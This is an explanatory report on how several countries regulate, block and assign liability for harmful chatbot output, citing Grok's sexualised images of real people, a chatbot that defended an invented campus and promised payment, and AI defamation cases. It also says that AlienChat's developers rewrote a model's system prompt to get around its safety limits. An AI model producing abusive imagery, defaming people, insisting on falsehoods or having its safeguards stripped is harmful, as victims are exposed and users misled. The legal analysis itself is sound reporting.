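In August 2025 Brazil's Attorney General's Office, which represents the federal government in legal matters, relied on the new ruling in a formal notice to Meta about chatbots. Users of Meta's AI Studio, a tool for building custom AI characters, had created some that looked and talked like children and took part in sexual conversations. The office demanded that Meta remove them immediately and explain how it protected minors on its services.

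The notice was not a court order and carried no penalty. But in it, the government reminded Meta that, after the June ruling, platforms had to remove unlawful user content even without a judge's involvement. Meta reportedly removed the characters the government had identified, so no court had to decide whether a character counts as user content when a user designs it but Meta's model generates its replies.

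Removal worked here because the characters had public profiles that journalists and officials could find and list. Removing them did not stop anyone from building a similar character under another name.

### Blocking Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available as a standalone service and also answers users publicly on X. Three governments acted against it within seven months.

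In July 2025, after an update, Grok gave vulgar answers about Turkey's President Erdoğan, his late mother and the republic's founder, Atatürk. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and on 9 July a criminal court ordered a block under article 8/A of the country's internet law, which allows restrictions to protect national security and public order. According to the law professor Yaman Akdeniz, the order covered about 50 of Grok's posts, a narrower block than many headlines suggested. The transport minister said a complete ban was possible if necessary, but Grok stayed available, so Turkey never had to set terms for its return.

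Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok itself. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the resulting images in its replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A system that relies on victims to report images one at a time could not keep up with that rate.

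Indonesia's communications ministry suspended access to Grok on 10 January 2026 under a 2020 ministerial regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. It restored access on 1 February, after X wrote to it describing new safeguards. Officials said they would keep testing the measures and would block Grok again if they found further violations.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It found the companies' responses inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse, and it restricted Grok on 11 January under the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. It lifted the restriction on 23 January, after X added safeguards, and said it would continue to monitor the service.

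The blocks were easy to evade. People in Malaysia could still get replies from Grok's account on X, including one stating that a virtual private network (VPN) would get around the restriction. The effect of these two blocks is also hard to separate from that of pressure on X from Britain and the European Union at the same time. On 14 January, the company announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. The blocks probably added to the pressure, and they let both governments withhold access to Grok until X answered them.

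On 2 January, India's IT ministry instead gave X 72 hours to act on the same images and warned that the company could lose its safe harbour. According to Indian officials, X then blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. This approach did not restrict lawful uses of Grok, but it relied on finding the images after Grok had published them.

### Do short deadlines protect victims?

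Indian members of parliament who wanted a shorter limit argued that a morphed image can spread and do irreparable harm within a few hours. According to ThePrint, X told their committee that it received 355 complaints from Indian users about sensitive adult content between April 2024 and May 2025 and acted on 83. These figures suggest that some victims get little help when they complain, though some of the complaints X did not act on may have been unfounded.

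A 2024 experiment by Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan is better evidence. They posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others within three weeks. Under American copyright law, X had to remove images promptly to keep its protection from liability, while the nudity reports relied only on the company's own policy. The sample was small and came from one platform. The result suggests that a legal duty can make a platform act on images it would otherwise ignore, but it does not show that a two-hour deadline works better than a 24-hour one.

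The evidence that such duties lead companies to remove lawful speech is also strong. In 2011, when India's limit was 36 hours, Rishabh Dara of the Centre for Internet and Society sent deliberately flawed removal requests to seven online companies, and six removed more than the law required. Companies are unlikely to be more careful with a three-hour limit. The posts in the 2026 court cases also suggest that lawful speech is being removed, but nobody has published an independent sample of Meta's 5.44 million restrictions, so the share of lawful posts among them is unknown.

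The government replies that most of the unlawful content its national cybercrime centre flagged in the past two years involved financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. That is a good reason to act quickly in those cases. But the states accounted for over 82% of the web addresses that authorities sent between March and July, and the government has not published a similar breakdown by type of content for the states.

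The evidence supports a very short deadline for removing intimate images and a longer one for most official notices. A moderator can usually recognise a nude picture at once, and the person in it can say whether they consented. Leaving it up for another day does serious harm, while wrongly hiding it for a day rarely does. It is harder to judge whether a video of a police operation incites violence, and three hours leaves little time to ask a lawyer. In urgent cases, such as a fraud in progress, a platform could hide the post at once and tell the user who had ordered it and why. The platform would then restore the post unless an independent body confirmed the order within a few days.

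### Why removal fails in private conversations

All these systems depend on content that other people can find. An Indian notice, for example, must give the content's exact location. If a chatbot tells a user that their family would be better off without them, the message has no public address and only the user sees it. No one else will report it, and the user may not recognise it as harmful.

Even when the user complains, deleting the message achieves little because the user has already read it. Deletion could also destroy evidence that the user's family or a court might need later. The software that compares copies would not help either, because the chatbot may give the next user the same advice in different words.

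The Turkish court could list Grok's insults in its order because Grok had posted them on X. If Grok had written them in a private chat, the court would have had no posts to list and could have acted only against the service as a whole.

Regulators could require providers to scan private conversations, and many providers already scan them for signs of suicide or child abuse. Reporting what they find to the state would be far more intrusive, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political opinions. It is usually more useful to order providers to change the product, for example by withdrawing a character or disabling a feature, as Meta and X eventually did. Safe harbour is also a poor fit for these conversations, because it protects companies that carry other people's words, and a chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own system.

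## Who pays or is punished when AI output does harm

Safe harbour rules do not settle who is responsible for what a chatbot writes, so courts mostly apply liability rules that predate chatbots. Prosecutors also rely on older offences, such as defamation and obscenity. Chinese courts have issued the most informative rulings so far, and Vietnam has written a compensation rule specifically for AI.

### Fault, strict liability and chat logs

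Suppose a hiker photographs a mushroom, a chatbot identifies it as edible, and the hiker eats it and spends a week in hospital. Under fault liability, the hiker must prove that they suffered damage, that the provider was careless, and that this carelessness caused the damage. Under strict liability, the hiker must still prove damage and causation, but not carelessness. They must usually also prove a defect, meaning the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

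An injured person will find it hard to prove that an AI provider was careless, because the provider holds the test results and knows which warnings its engineers ignored. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but in many countries it covers only products. China's Civil Code makes producers strictly liable for defective products, while liability for harm from a service normally requires fault. The product liability laws of Japan and South Korea define a product as a manufactured or processed movable object. An online chatbot probably falls outside both laws, but a talking toy containing the same model would be covered. India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 covers deficient services but excludes free ones, which could leave out most chatbot users.

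Whichever rule applies, the hiker has to show that the chatbot gave the wrong answer and that they ate the mushroom because of it. The chat log is often the only proof of the answer, because the same question may produce a different one the next day and the provider may have replaced the model by the time of the trial. Users can usually save their own conversations, but a person defamed by a chatbot in someone else's chat may never see the text.

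### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In June 2025, a Chinese user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it described a nonexistent campus. Sixth Tone reports that it kept stating that the campus existed. When the user presented evidence, it generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, along with text suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

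The court dismissed his claim in a ruling it publicised on 29 December 2025, which became widely known in January. Neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) gives the court's reasoning in detail.

The judges held that the chatbot's promise to pay was not legally binding. Under Chinese law only people and organisations can make a binding declaration, and there was no evidence that the company had used the chatbot to say it would pay. The judges also found that the user could not reasonably rely on such a statement from a system known to be unpredictable. A shop that programs its chatbot to offer refunds might be held to those offers, because it would be using the chatbot to communicate its own terms.

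The court also classified the chatbot as a service. It reasoned that generative AI has no standardised, stable quality that an inspector could check, and that strict liability would burden providers and slow innovation. The user therefore had to prove fault, which the court assessed by looking at three duties:

1. Providers must control illegal and harmful content strictly, but they do not have to guarantee that every answer is accurate.
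2. They must tell users prominently that the AI can be wrong, with specific warnings for professional questions that involve personal safety or property.
3. They must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry, so that the service is about as reliable as the market average.

The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also completed the security assessment and filing that China requires, which the court counted as evidence of care.

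The market-average test is lenient on the industry, because if every leading chatbot invents campuses at about the same rate, each provider can meet the standard without solving the problem. But the user would probably have lost under strict liability too, because he had not shown any real loss. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to the hiker, who asked about personal safety and has a hospital bill. The court expected more of services that offer health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship. Other Chinese courts can also depart from the ruling, since it is not a binding precedent.

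### False statements about real people

Li Xiaoliang, a Chinese lawyer, had more success when he sued over a false statement about himself. In September 2024, he searched for his name on Baidu's search engine and found an AI answer with the false claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Li sent a legal letter and complained repeatedly through hotlines, but the claim never fully disappeared, according to Legal Daily's website.

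Li asked Baidu to post an apology at the top of its homepage for eight months, and to pay 150,000 yuan for lost income plus damages for distress. Baidu argued that AI errors were unforeseeable this early and that the law should treat technology as neutral. The courts found Baidu at fault because the answer clearly identified Li and was bound to damage his reputation. But they awarded him no money, because the technology was new and Baidu had eventually taken steps to correct the problem. Baidu did have to apologise, according to the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026).

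The ruling is compatible with the one in Hangzhou. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes what appears to be the appeal decision in Li's case as stopping short of strict liability. Li could also point to a damaged reputation and to complaints that Baidu had failed to resolve, while the Hangzhou user had neither. In a copyright case summarised by the OECD, an AI search platform that had displayed links to pirated television escaped liability because it acted promptly and had not intended to infringe. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, advises AI providers to keep records of complaints, removals and the exact warnings that users saw.

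After his victory, Li confirmed in September 2026 that he had received Baidu's written apology, but the company's AI now seemed to block his name, according to 网易's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权 当事人称已收到百度书面道歉，名字疑似被AI屏蔽* (2026). Blocking a name is an easy way to prevent more false answers about a person, but it also prevents accurate ones, which a lawyer wants potential clients to find.

People who publish AI text are in a weaker legal position than the companies that supply it. In March 2026, the Beijing Internet Court described a case about a video on a livestreaming host's death. According to the video, the host had worked 15 hours a day, and the host's team had pressed for more broadcasts despite a doctor's advice to rest. The agency that employed the host sued for 30,000 yuan.

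The defendant produced a screen recording to show that AI had written the script. He had asked it for a script that encouraged viewers to look after their health, then told it to add material from online reports. The AI searched several platforms and revised the text, which he read out unchanged. The recording confirmed his account, but it also showed that he had checked nothing, which is probably why he lost. The court held that anyone who publishes AI-generated content must verify it, and ordered him to apologise and pay some compensation. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that he had also failed to label the video. In a similar case, which Guangdong's high court published as a model for others, a user was held liable for posting AI-generated falsehoods about a company, according to China Intellectual Property News.

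The injured party can also be a platform. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered two AI providers in Zhejiang province to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for unfair competition because they had used AI to mass-produce fake product endorsements on it (Jiang, 2026, *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*).

In September 2025, the Bombay High Court granted the Indian singer Asha Bhosle an interim order against companies that offered AI versions of her voice. The judge held that merely supplying a tool that turns any voice into a celebrity's without the celebrity's permission violates the celebrity's rights. This is stricter on providers than the Chinese rulings, but the order was preliminary and concerned a product built around imitation. In June 2025, a Seoul court ordered the maker of the companion chatbot Lee Luda to compensate users whose private messages it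 had used to develop the chatbot. The awards were at most a few hundred dollars each.

### Prison for the developers of a companion app

AlienChat, a Chinese companion app, launched in June 2023. On 3 December 2026, a Shanghai appeal court upheld prison sentences of four years and one and a half years for two of the people behind it, because it had produced obscene chats.

The developers had connected the app to a foreign language model and rewritten its system prompt to get around the model's moral limits. A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before each conversation. They promoted popular characters in a ranking and rewarded the users who wrote them. The app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $530,000), according to Yangtse Evening Post. Police detained the two developers in April 2024 after a user reported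 the app.

In the criminal trial, the prosecution relied on chat logs that no private claimant could have collected, including intimate conversations that users had thought were private. Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They classified 3,618 of the chats, or 29%, as obscene, and these involved 141 of the 150 users.

The police, prosecutors and courts classified the crime differently. Beijing News reports that police detained one defendant for producing obscene material for profit, but prosecutors eventually charged him with disseminating it. In September 2025, the trial court convicted both men of producing it, mainly because they had rewritten the prompts. The appeal court changed the convictions to producing and disseminating it but did not change the sentences.

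The dispute matters because each chat went to a single user, who had helped write it. A conviction for producing obscene material treats the developer as its maker, even though the user typed the requests and the model generated the words. Adding dissemination suggests that the appeal judges saw privately sending such text to thousands of separate users as a way of spreading it. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) also reported that the judges had adjourned the case in January 2026 to consider whether they needed experts to explain the technology.

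A court in Yuyao, in China's Zhejiang province, jailed six people who had built a service that generated sexual chats and images. They launched it on a foreign platform in January 2025 and earned about $24,000. They argued that users had chosen the characters and entered the instructions. Legal Daily reports that the court rejected this argument because users could act only within a framework the developers had built, which gave the developers real control over the output. The sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months.

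The Yuyao service had produced more than 370,000 still images. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in the case, thinks courts should distinguish public distribution from closed conversations and partly discount such totals, since one click can generate a whole batch. Otherwise, almost every AI case would look enormous under sentencing thresholds that lawmakers set for people who copied videos by hand.

In both cases the developers had deliberately disabled safety limits for profit. The rulings do not establish that a provider commits a crime when a user gets around safeguards the provider tried to maintain. In April 2025, police in Japan arrested four people accused of selling posters of obscene AI-generated images made with freely available software, but did not arrest the software's makers.

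### Vietnam's rule for high-risk systems

Vietnam's AI law requires the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate victims even if the deployer broke no rule. Article 29, in VGP's translation, exempts the deployer only if the victim intentionally caused all of the damage, or if the damage resulted from an emergency or an event beyond anyone's control.

Vietnam's list of 46 high-risk AI systems has been in force since 15 August 2026, according to Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). Transport accounts for 31 of them and health care for two, including AI in surgical robots that treats patients without staff confirming each change. The published examples do not include general-purpose chatbots, AI companions or news sites, but some chatbots could fall under the entry for education systems that automatically provide self-study content from uncontrolled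 data sources.

Suppose a tutoring centre in Hue uses such a chatbot and follows every regulation. The chatbot takes a chemistry experiment from an unreliable website, and a student burns a hand. The student's parents must show the injury and its connection to the chatbot, but they do not have to prove that the centre made a mistake. They therefore avoid a dispute between the centre, the provider and the developer about whose error it was.

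The centre can then ask the provider or developer to reimburse it, but the English translations differ on when. VGP's translation makes this right "subject to any agreement between the parties", so the centre could apparently claim even if its contract did not mention reimbursement. The translation from the official gazette in Viet Nam News' *Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence* allows a claim only "if there is an agreement". On that reading, a centre that accepted the provider's standard terms without a reimbursement clause would bear the whole cost, so small deployers have reason to negotiate such a clause in advance.

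Under Article 29(4), which covers outside interference, a hacker who had changed the chatbot's instructions would have to pay. The centre or the provider would share liability only if it was at fault for letting the hacker in, for example by never changing a default password. Under joint liability, the parents could claim the full amount from the centre and leave it to pursue the others. But if the centre had protected the system properly, the family's only claim might be against a hacker nobody can identify. The law therefore protects the student better against an unexplained AI error than against a successful attack.

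Providers of high-risk systems must keep logs, and inspectors can demand them, along with training data, to find out who was responsible. The law does not give victims the same direct access, but it requires the authorities to publish their inspection conclusions. The parents could therefore ask for an inspection and use its findings in court.

For other systems, including most chatbots, ordinary civil law determines who pays. It is also unclear how the compensation rule applies to education systems already running on 15 August 2026, because their providers and deployers have until 1 September 2027 to meet their obligations.

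### Brazil's consumer code

Brazil's Consumer Defence Code of 1990 makes suppliers strictly liable for both defective products and defective services. Whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which mattered so much in Hangzhou, would therefore hardly matter in Brazil. A free chatbot might also be covered, since Brazilian courts have applied the code to free online services that earn money indirectly, for instance from advertising.

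Under article 14, a service is defective if it is less safe than a consumer can expect, given its foreseeable results and risks. The provider can also be liable for giving inadequate information about those risks. The hiker would have to show the harm and its link to the answer. The provider would then have to prove that the service had no defect or that the hiker or someone else was solely to blame. Judges can also shift the burden of proof on other points when the consumer's account is plausible or the consumer is at a disadvantage, which helps the consumer when the provider holds the logs.

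The provider would probably argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. That argument could work when a chatbot invents a campus, but it is less convincing when an app invites people to photograph mushrooms and answers confidently. Excluding liability in the terms of service would not help, because the code makes such clauses void. A clear warning on the screen might help, since it affects how much safety a user can expect.

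Under the code, sufficiently precise information about a product or service also binds the supplier. If an airline's chatbot quotes a fare, the passenger has a good argument that the airline must honour it. The 100,000 yuan promise would be harder to enforce under this rule, because it was not an offer of anything the company sold.

People who never used the service can also rely on the code. Article 17 treats everyone harmed by a defective product or service as a consumer, which may help someone defamed by a chatbot in another person's conversation.

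### Criminal liability for publication in the Gulf

In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, publishing a false accusation online can be a crime whether a person or an AI wrote it. The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law punishes insults and accusations that expose another person to punishment or contempt. Emirates 24|7's *UAE warns online insults and defamation can lead to fines* (2026) reports that offenders face jail and fines of up to AED 500,000 (about $136,000). A separate article of the law punishes altering a recording or photograph to defame someone, so it can apply to deepfakes even though it doesn't mention AI.

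The UAE offence requires the use of an information network but not a large audience. A user who asks a chatbot about a neighbour and reads a false accusation has published nothing, but can be prosecuted for forwarding the answer to the residents' WhatsApp group. The fact that an AI wrote the words would not in itself be a defence.

Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law punishes electronic defamation with up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 riyals (about $133,000), or both. Such laws deter accurate reporting as well as careless reposting. A patient who uses a chatbot to draft an honest complaint about a clinic risks a criminal case, whereas in a purely civil system the patient would normally have to pay money at worst.

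### A doctor falsely accused

Suppose an AI-operated news site publishes 200 health stories a day, and its owner reads none of them. The software summarises the trial of a surgeon convicted of operating while drunk, but replaces the surgeon's name with that of a doctor who testified as an expert. Forty thousand people read the article, and several of the doctor's patients cancel their appointments.

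In China, the doctor's best claim is against the site's owner. Under the Beijing court's approach, the owner had to verify the story, and the cancelled appointments are evidence of loss. To win a claim against the language model's provider, the doctor would have to prove fault. The provider would point to its warnings and to the owner's decision to publish the text without reading it. Li's case against Baidu was easier because Baidu both generated the false answer and displayed it to the public. The doctor's claim against the provider would be stronger if the provider had ignored a complaint and its model kept repeating the accusation.

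Criminal defamation in China carries up to three years in prison, but only if the offender invented the accusation or knowingly spread it. The case must also be serious, and 5,000 views are enough to meet that requirement. If a site publishes a false AI-generated story about a doctor and its owner doesn't know the story is false, the owner does not meet the knowledge requirement. If the owner keeps the story online after the doctor sends proof that it is false, the doctor can bring a private prosecution, and the court can ask the police to help gather evidence.

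In Brazil, both the author of a defamatory article and the owner of the publication can be liable. If an AI wrote the article, the claim falls on the owner. The Supreme Federal Court ruled in 2024 that press organisations are liable only for intent or gross negligence, such as an obvious failure to check the facts. Publishing an AI's false report of a named person's conviction without reading it would probably meet that test. That person could also sue the AI provider as a victim under article 17 of the consumer code, but the provider would argue that only the owner was to blame. Falsely accusing someone of a crime is itself a crime in Brazil, but it requires intent, so a prosecution over the original mistake would probably fail.

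The owner faces the greatest risk of prosecution in the UAE. The doctor could file a criminal complaint under the cybercrime law and seek compensation for damage to their reputation. The owner could argue that they never read the article and so didn't intend to defame anyone, but that defence would be much weaker after a complaint. Separately, the party responsible for the site would be liable for false news under the media law. Readers who reposted the article could also face complaints.

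| | China | Brazil | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against the site's owner | Strong, because publishers must verify AI text | Strong if failing to check was gross negligence | Strong, alongside a criminal complaint |
| Claim against the AI provider | Requires fault; stronger after an ignored complaint | Arguable under the consumer code | Uncertain under general civil law |
| Criminal case | Owner, if they knew the story was false | Owner, if they acted with intent | Owner, and people who repost the story |

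If an AI-written article on a website falsely says a doctor was convicted of a crime, the doctor must find out which company's model wrote it before suing that company. The labels embedded in AI output under China's rules could identify the company, unless the site has removed them. Elsewhere, the doctor may depend on the site's owner, who has the prompts and could show whether the model invented the conviction or the site's software gave it the wrong name.

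## What applies where a country has no binding AI rules

A doctor falsely accused in an AI-written article can sue in Brazil, or file a complaint in the UAE, under laws that predate language models. In much of Africa and Latin America, people harmed by AI depend mainly on data protection, cybercrime, consumer, media and child protection law, because their country has no AI statute or has one that requires little of companies.

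### What the older laws can reach

Data protection law applies when a chatbot's provider handles information about identifiable people, including what users type and any personal details in the training data. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection agency used this law to stop Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. The agency lifted the order in August, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to refuse. Data protection law can also help people correct false statements about themselves. It does not cover an AI-written report of a bank collapse that mentions no one, or bad advice from a chatbot that keeps its users' data safe.

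Cybercrime law punishes people who use computers to deceive, harass or expose others. South Africa's Cybercrimes Act of 2020 forbids sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, and its definition includes simulated images made by any means, so it covered AI-generated nudes before the tools for making them became common. But cybercrime offences usually require a person to have acted intentionally. If a chatbot falsely says a teacher committed a crime, the user who asked an innocent question has committed no offence, and the provider probably didn't intend the answer.

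Consumer law deals with misleading claims and unsafe products. South Africa's Consumer Protection Act counts information, data and software as goods, and suppliers can be strictly liable when defective goods injure someone. A hiker poisoned after a chatbot misidentified a mushroom would have a better argument there than in China, although it is unclear whether the Act covers a free chatbot used through a browser. Consumer law offers less to people who were never customers, such as viewers deceived by a deepfake.

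Media law holds an outlet responsible for what it publishes, whether a reporter or an AI wrote it. The law seldom applies to private conversations with a chatbot, and regulators may be unable to find an editor behind an anonymous account that posts AI-generated news.

Child protection laws usually ban sexual images of children and can restrict what companies offer to minors, but they don't protect adults. Older statutes rarely address companion chatbots that make teenagers emotionally dependent without sexual content, although Brazil's 2025 child protection statute goes further.

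Where a country has no binding AI rules, its existing laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong. They seldom require providers to test a chatbot before launch or to label a video generator's output as AI-generated.

### Kenya's rules for journalists

Kenya has binding AI rules for the media but none for chatbots. Kenya Gazette's *The Code of Conduct for Media Practice, 2025* (2025) requires journalists and media companies to tell the audience whenever they have used AI to create, modify or edit editorial material. A human editor must review and approve the material before publication. Cloning a real person's face, voice or persona requires informed consent, unless the public interest justifies it and the law allows it. The code took effect on 29 July 2025, according to Pulse Kenya's *New broadcasting code comes into effect* (2025).

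The video channel described in the section on licences, which has no human editor, would break this code with every bulletin. The code makes the editor, or whoever else is in charge of content, responsible for everything the outlet publishes, including advertisements. Its disclosure duty has no exception for routine edits, so a newspaper that uses AI to sharpen a photograph apparently has to tell its readers. Vietnam would not require this.

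Other Kenyan law applies to AI less directly. The Media Council of Kenya's *Media Guide on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Kenya* explains that the Data Protection Act restricts decisions that a machine makes without human input and that seriously affect someone. The Act also requires an impact assessment for high-risk data processing. The restriction would cover a chatbot that rejects loan applications, but not one that only gives poor advice about loans.

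A Senate bill would have gone much further. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), a new AI commissioner would sort systems into four risk levels. All providers and deployers would have to disclose a system's purpose and degree of automation, so the bill would cover ordinary consumer chatbots. Systems in critical sectors such as health care would need risk and human rights assessments before deployment. Anyone who made or shared AI content using a person's likeness without explicit consent, in a way likely to cause harm, could face two years in prison and a fine of 5 million shillings (about $39,000).

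The bill followed a court case about the lack of such rules. iAfrica (2026) reports that the High Court issued an order on 6 February in response to a petition arguing that the absence of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality.

In August 2026, Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) listed Kenya's AI bill as awaiting its second reading. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi finds the concern reasonable, since many Kenyan AI companies are start-ups with thin margins that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care or lending. On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead,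 2026) reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill, though a committee's recommendation does not by itself end a bill.

The committee had a point about the criminal penalties. Under the bill, a founder who launched a high-risk system without the required assessment could go to prison even if nobody was harmed. But the Senate could remove that penalty and keep the disclosure duty, which would cost a small company very little.

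### Cybercrime law against journalists and critics

Kenya has no AI law, so prosecutors have used the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 against people who posted AI images of the president. They charged a student, David Mokaya, with publishing false information over an AI-generated picture of President William Ruto's coffin. A court acquitted him in February 2026, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kenya court due to rule on cybercrimes law* (2026).

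In January 2026 prosecutors charged Harrison Mumia, the head of an atheist society, over images suggesting that President Ruto was critically ill or dead (Citizen Digital, *Atheists’ leader Mumia charged over publishing false images of President Ruto*, 2026). Nairobi Leo (2026) reports that the charge sheet cited section 22, which made it a crime to publish false information.

Kenya's Court of Appeal struck down sections 22 and 23 of the act on 6 March 2026 but upheld other disputed parts, according to CPJ's *Kenya court strikes down ‘fake news’ sections of cyber law* (2026). ARTICLE 19's *Kenya* (2026) explains that the surviving cyber harassment offence in section 27 carries up to ten years in prison, the same maximum that section 23 had carried.

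The case is still open. On 17 July 2026, the Supreme Court of Kenya gave the speaker of the National Assembly seven more days to file a notice of appeal (*The Speaker, National Assembly v The Bloggers Association of Kenya*). The public prosecutor had already appealed, arguing that the judgment left a gap in the law on false publications. That gap exists for fake reports that cause panic without naming anyone, but it is smaller for deepfakes of real people, who can still sue for defamation.

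The act's use against journalists is a good reason not to restore the old wording. Police detained the reporter Peter Maseke Mwita for seven days after he posted allegations about a politician and a criminal gang in a WhatsApp group. He says he meant to send the message to a police officer he had asked for comment. Another reporter, Collins Kweyu, spent a night in detention after asking a judge to respond to corruption allegations. The blogger Albert Ojwang died in custody in June 2025 after police arrested him on charges of publishing false information, and a post-mortem found that he had probably been beaten to death. None of these cases concerned AI-generated media, but a vague ban on falsehood written with deepfakes in mind could be used in the same way.

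CPJ describes similar risks in Zimbabwe and Zambia. Zimbabwe held the journalist Blessed Mhlanga in pre-trial detention for 73 days under its cyber law for interviewing a war veteran. Zambia passed cyber laws in 2025 with provisions that CPJ believes amount to criminal defamation.

Kenya's High Court struck down two more state powers on 2 July 2026. Gichigi (2026), in *High Court strikes down State website-blocking powers in Cybercrimes Act*, reports that a government committee can no longer order internet companies to block websites and apps without a court's approval. The committee therefore could not block Grok on its own, as Indonesia's ministry did.

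The judge also struck down an offence of communicating with someone in a way "likely to cause" suicide, because the wording was too vague. This was probably the Kenyan offence that came closest to covering chatbots that encourage self-harm, although prosecutors would have struggled to apply it to a company whose software wrote the message. A duty on providers to detect suicidal users and show them a helpline number would be more precise and would not threaten journalists.

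### Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt

Nigeria's proposed AI rules are part of a broader digital economy bill, which officials have repeatedly described as almost finished. On 10 November 2025, allAfrica (2025) reported that the president was expected to sign it that week. In January, WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) gave March as the expected date. In June, the Senate was still "nearing passage" of the bill, according to NALTF's *Senate, NDPC Collaborate to Strengthen Digital Infrastructure* (2026). The bill does not appear to have become law by 6 December 2026.

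The bill would let Nigeria's technology agency classify AI systems by risk and require transparency. It would also require annual impact assessments for high-stakes uses in areas such as finance and public administration. A general-purpose chatbot would probably have transparency duties but no annual assessment. WeeTracker puts the fines at up to 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2% of annual revenue. The percentage matters much more for a large foreign provider because the fixed amount is so small.

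Nigerians rely on the constitutional right to privacy, the Data Protection Act of 2023, consumer law and a cybercrime act. In January 2026 the Lagos High Court ordered Meta to pay the human rights lawyer Femi Falana $25,000 over a Facebook video that falsely presented him as having a prostate disease. Falana sued for invasion of privacy, and his claim did not depend on how the video was made. The same argument could work against a platform that hosts a deepfake. It would be harder to use against the provider of the video generator, which may not know the video exists.

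On 10 April 2026, South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy that proposed several new watchdogs and a special insurance fund, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). The news site News24 then discovered that some of the draft's academic sources did not exist. DLA Piper (2026) puts the share of fictitious references at 10% or more. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April, and ITWeb (2026) reports that it became official in June.

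South Africa's draft AI policy, since withdrawn, would not have bound any company. Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026) shows that, even before the withdrawal, the government did not expect supporting regulations until the 2027/2028 financial year. For now, the country applies its data protection, consumer and cybercrime laws.

In January 2025 South Africa's High Court in KwaZulu-Natal found that lawyers had relied on court cases that did not exist, and it referred them to their professional regulator. The judge suspected that a chatbot had produced the citations. Existing professional rules were enough to deal with the lawyers because they had a duty to check their sources, but no comparable duty applied to the chatbot's provider.

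In Egypt, the 2018 cybercrime law punishes anyone who uses software to link a person's data to indecent content or to present that data in a way that harms their honour, a description that fits many deepfakes. A separate 2018 media law extends its ban on false news to personal accounts with at least 5,000 followers, so it can cover an AI-operated account, but it also gives officials power over critical bloggers. The data protection regulator issues licences and enforces the data protection law, according to Hashish, El Abd and colleagues (2026), in *Doing Business In... 2026*. These powers may affect chatbot providers that handle Egyptians' data.

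Egypt's AI documents are still guidance. In March 2026 the government published generative AI guidelines and a national framework, which the OECD's *Guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes as covering the public and private sectors. The framework has four risk tiers and is meant to inform a future law, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines*. *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt*, by the Egyptian rights group AFTE, reports that members of parliament have proposed several AI bills while the government works on the issue separately. None of the bills appears to be in force.

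Egypt might pass a law on protecting children online before it passes one on AI. In February 2026 Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly said the government was finalising rules that would require digital platforms to keep a legal representative in Egypt, which would give regulators a local contact at foreign social networks (Daily News Egypt's *Egypt fast-tracks legislation to protect children from harmful online content* (2026)). The announcement concerned social media and electronic games, so the rules would cover chatbots only if the final definition of a platform were broad enough.

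### How African newsrooms work without AI rules

Broadcast Media Africa's *AI Ready But Unregulated* (2026) describes a webinar on 19 March 2026 at which news executives from several African countries discussed their use of AI. The participants included managers from South Africa's public broadcaster SABC, Nigeria's Arise News and the Zimbabwe Broadcasting Corporation. They said journalists often used their own AI tools to transcribe interviews, write scripts and edit pictures, without formal agreement or supervision. Effort Magoso, who runs news at the Zimbabwean broadcaster, said this left journalists to manage complex tools without guidance.

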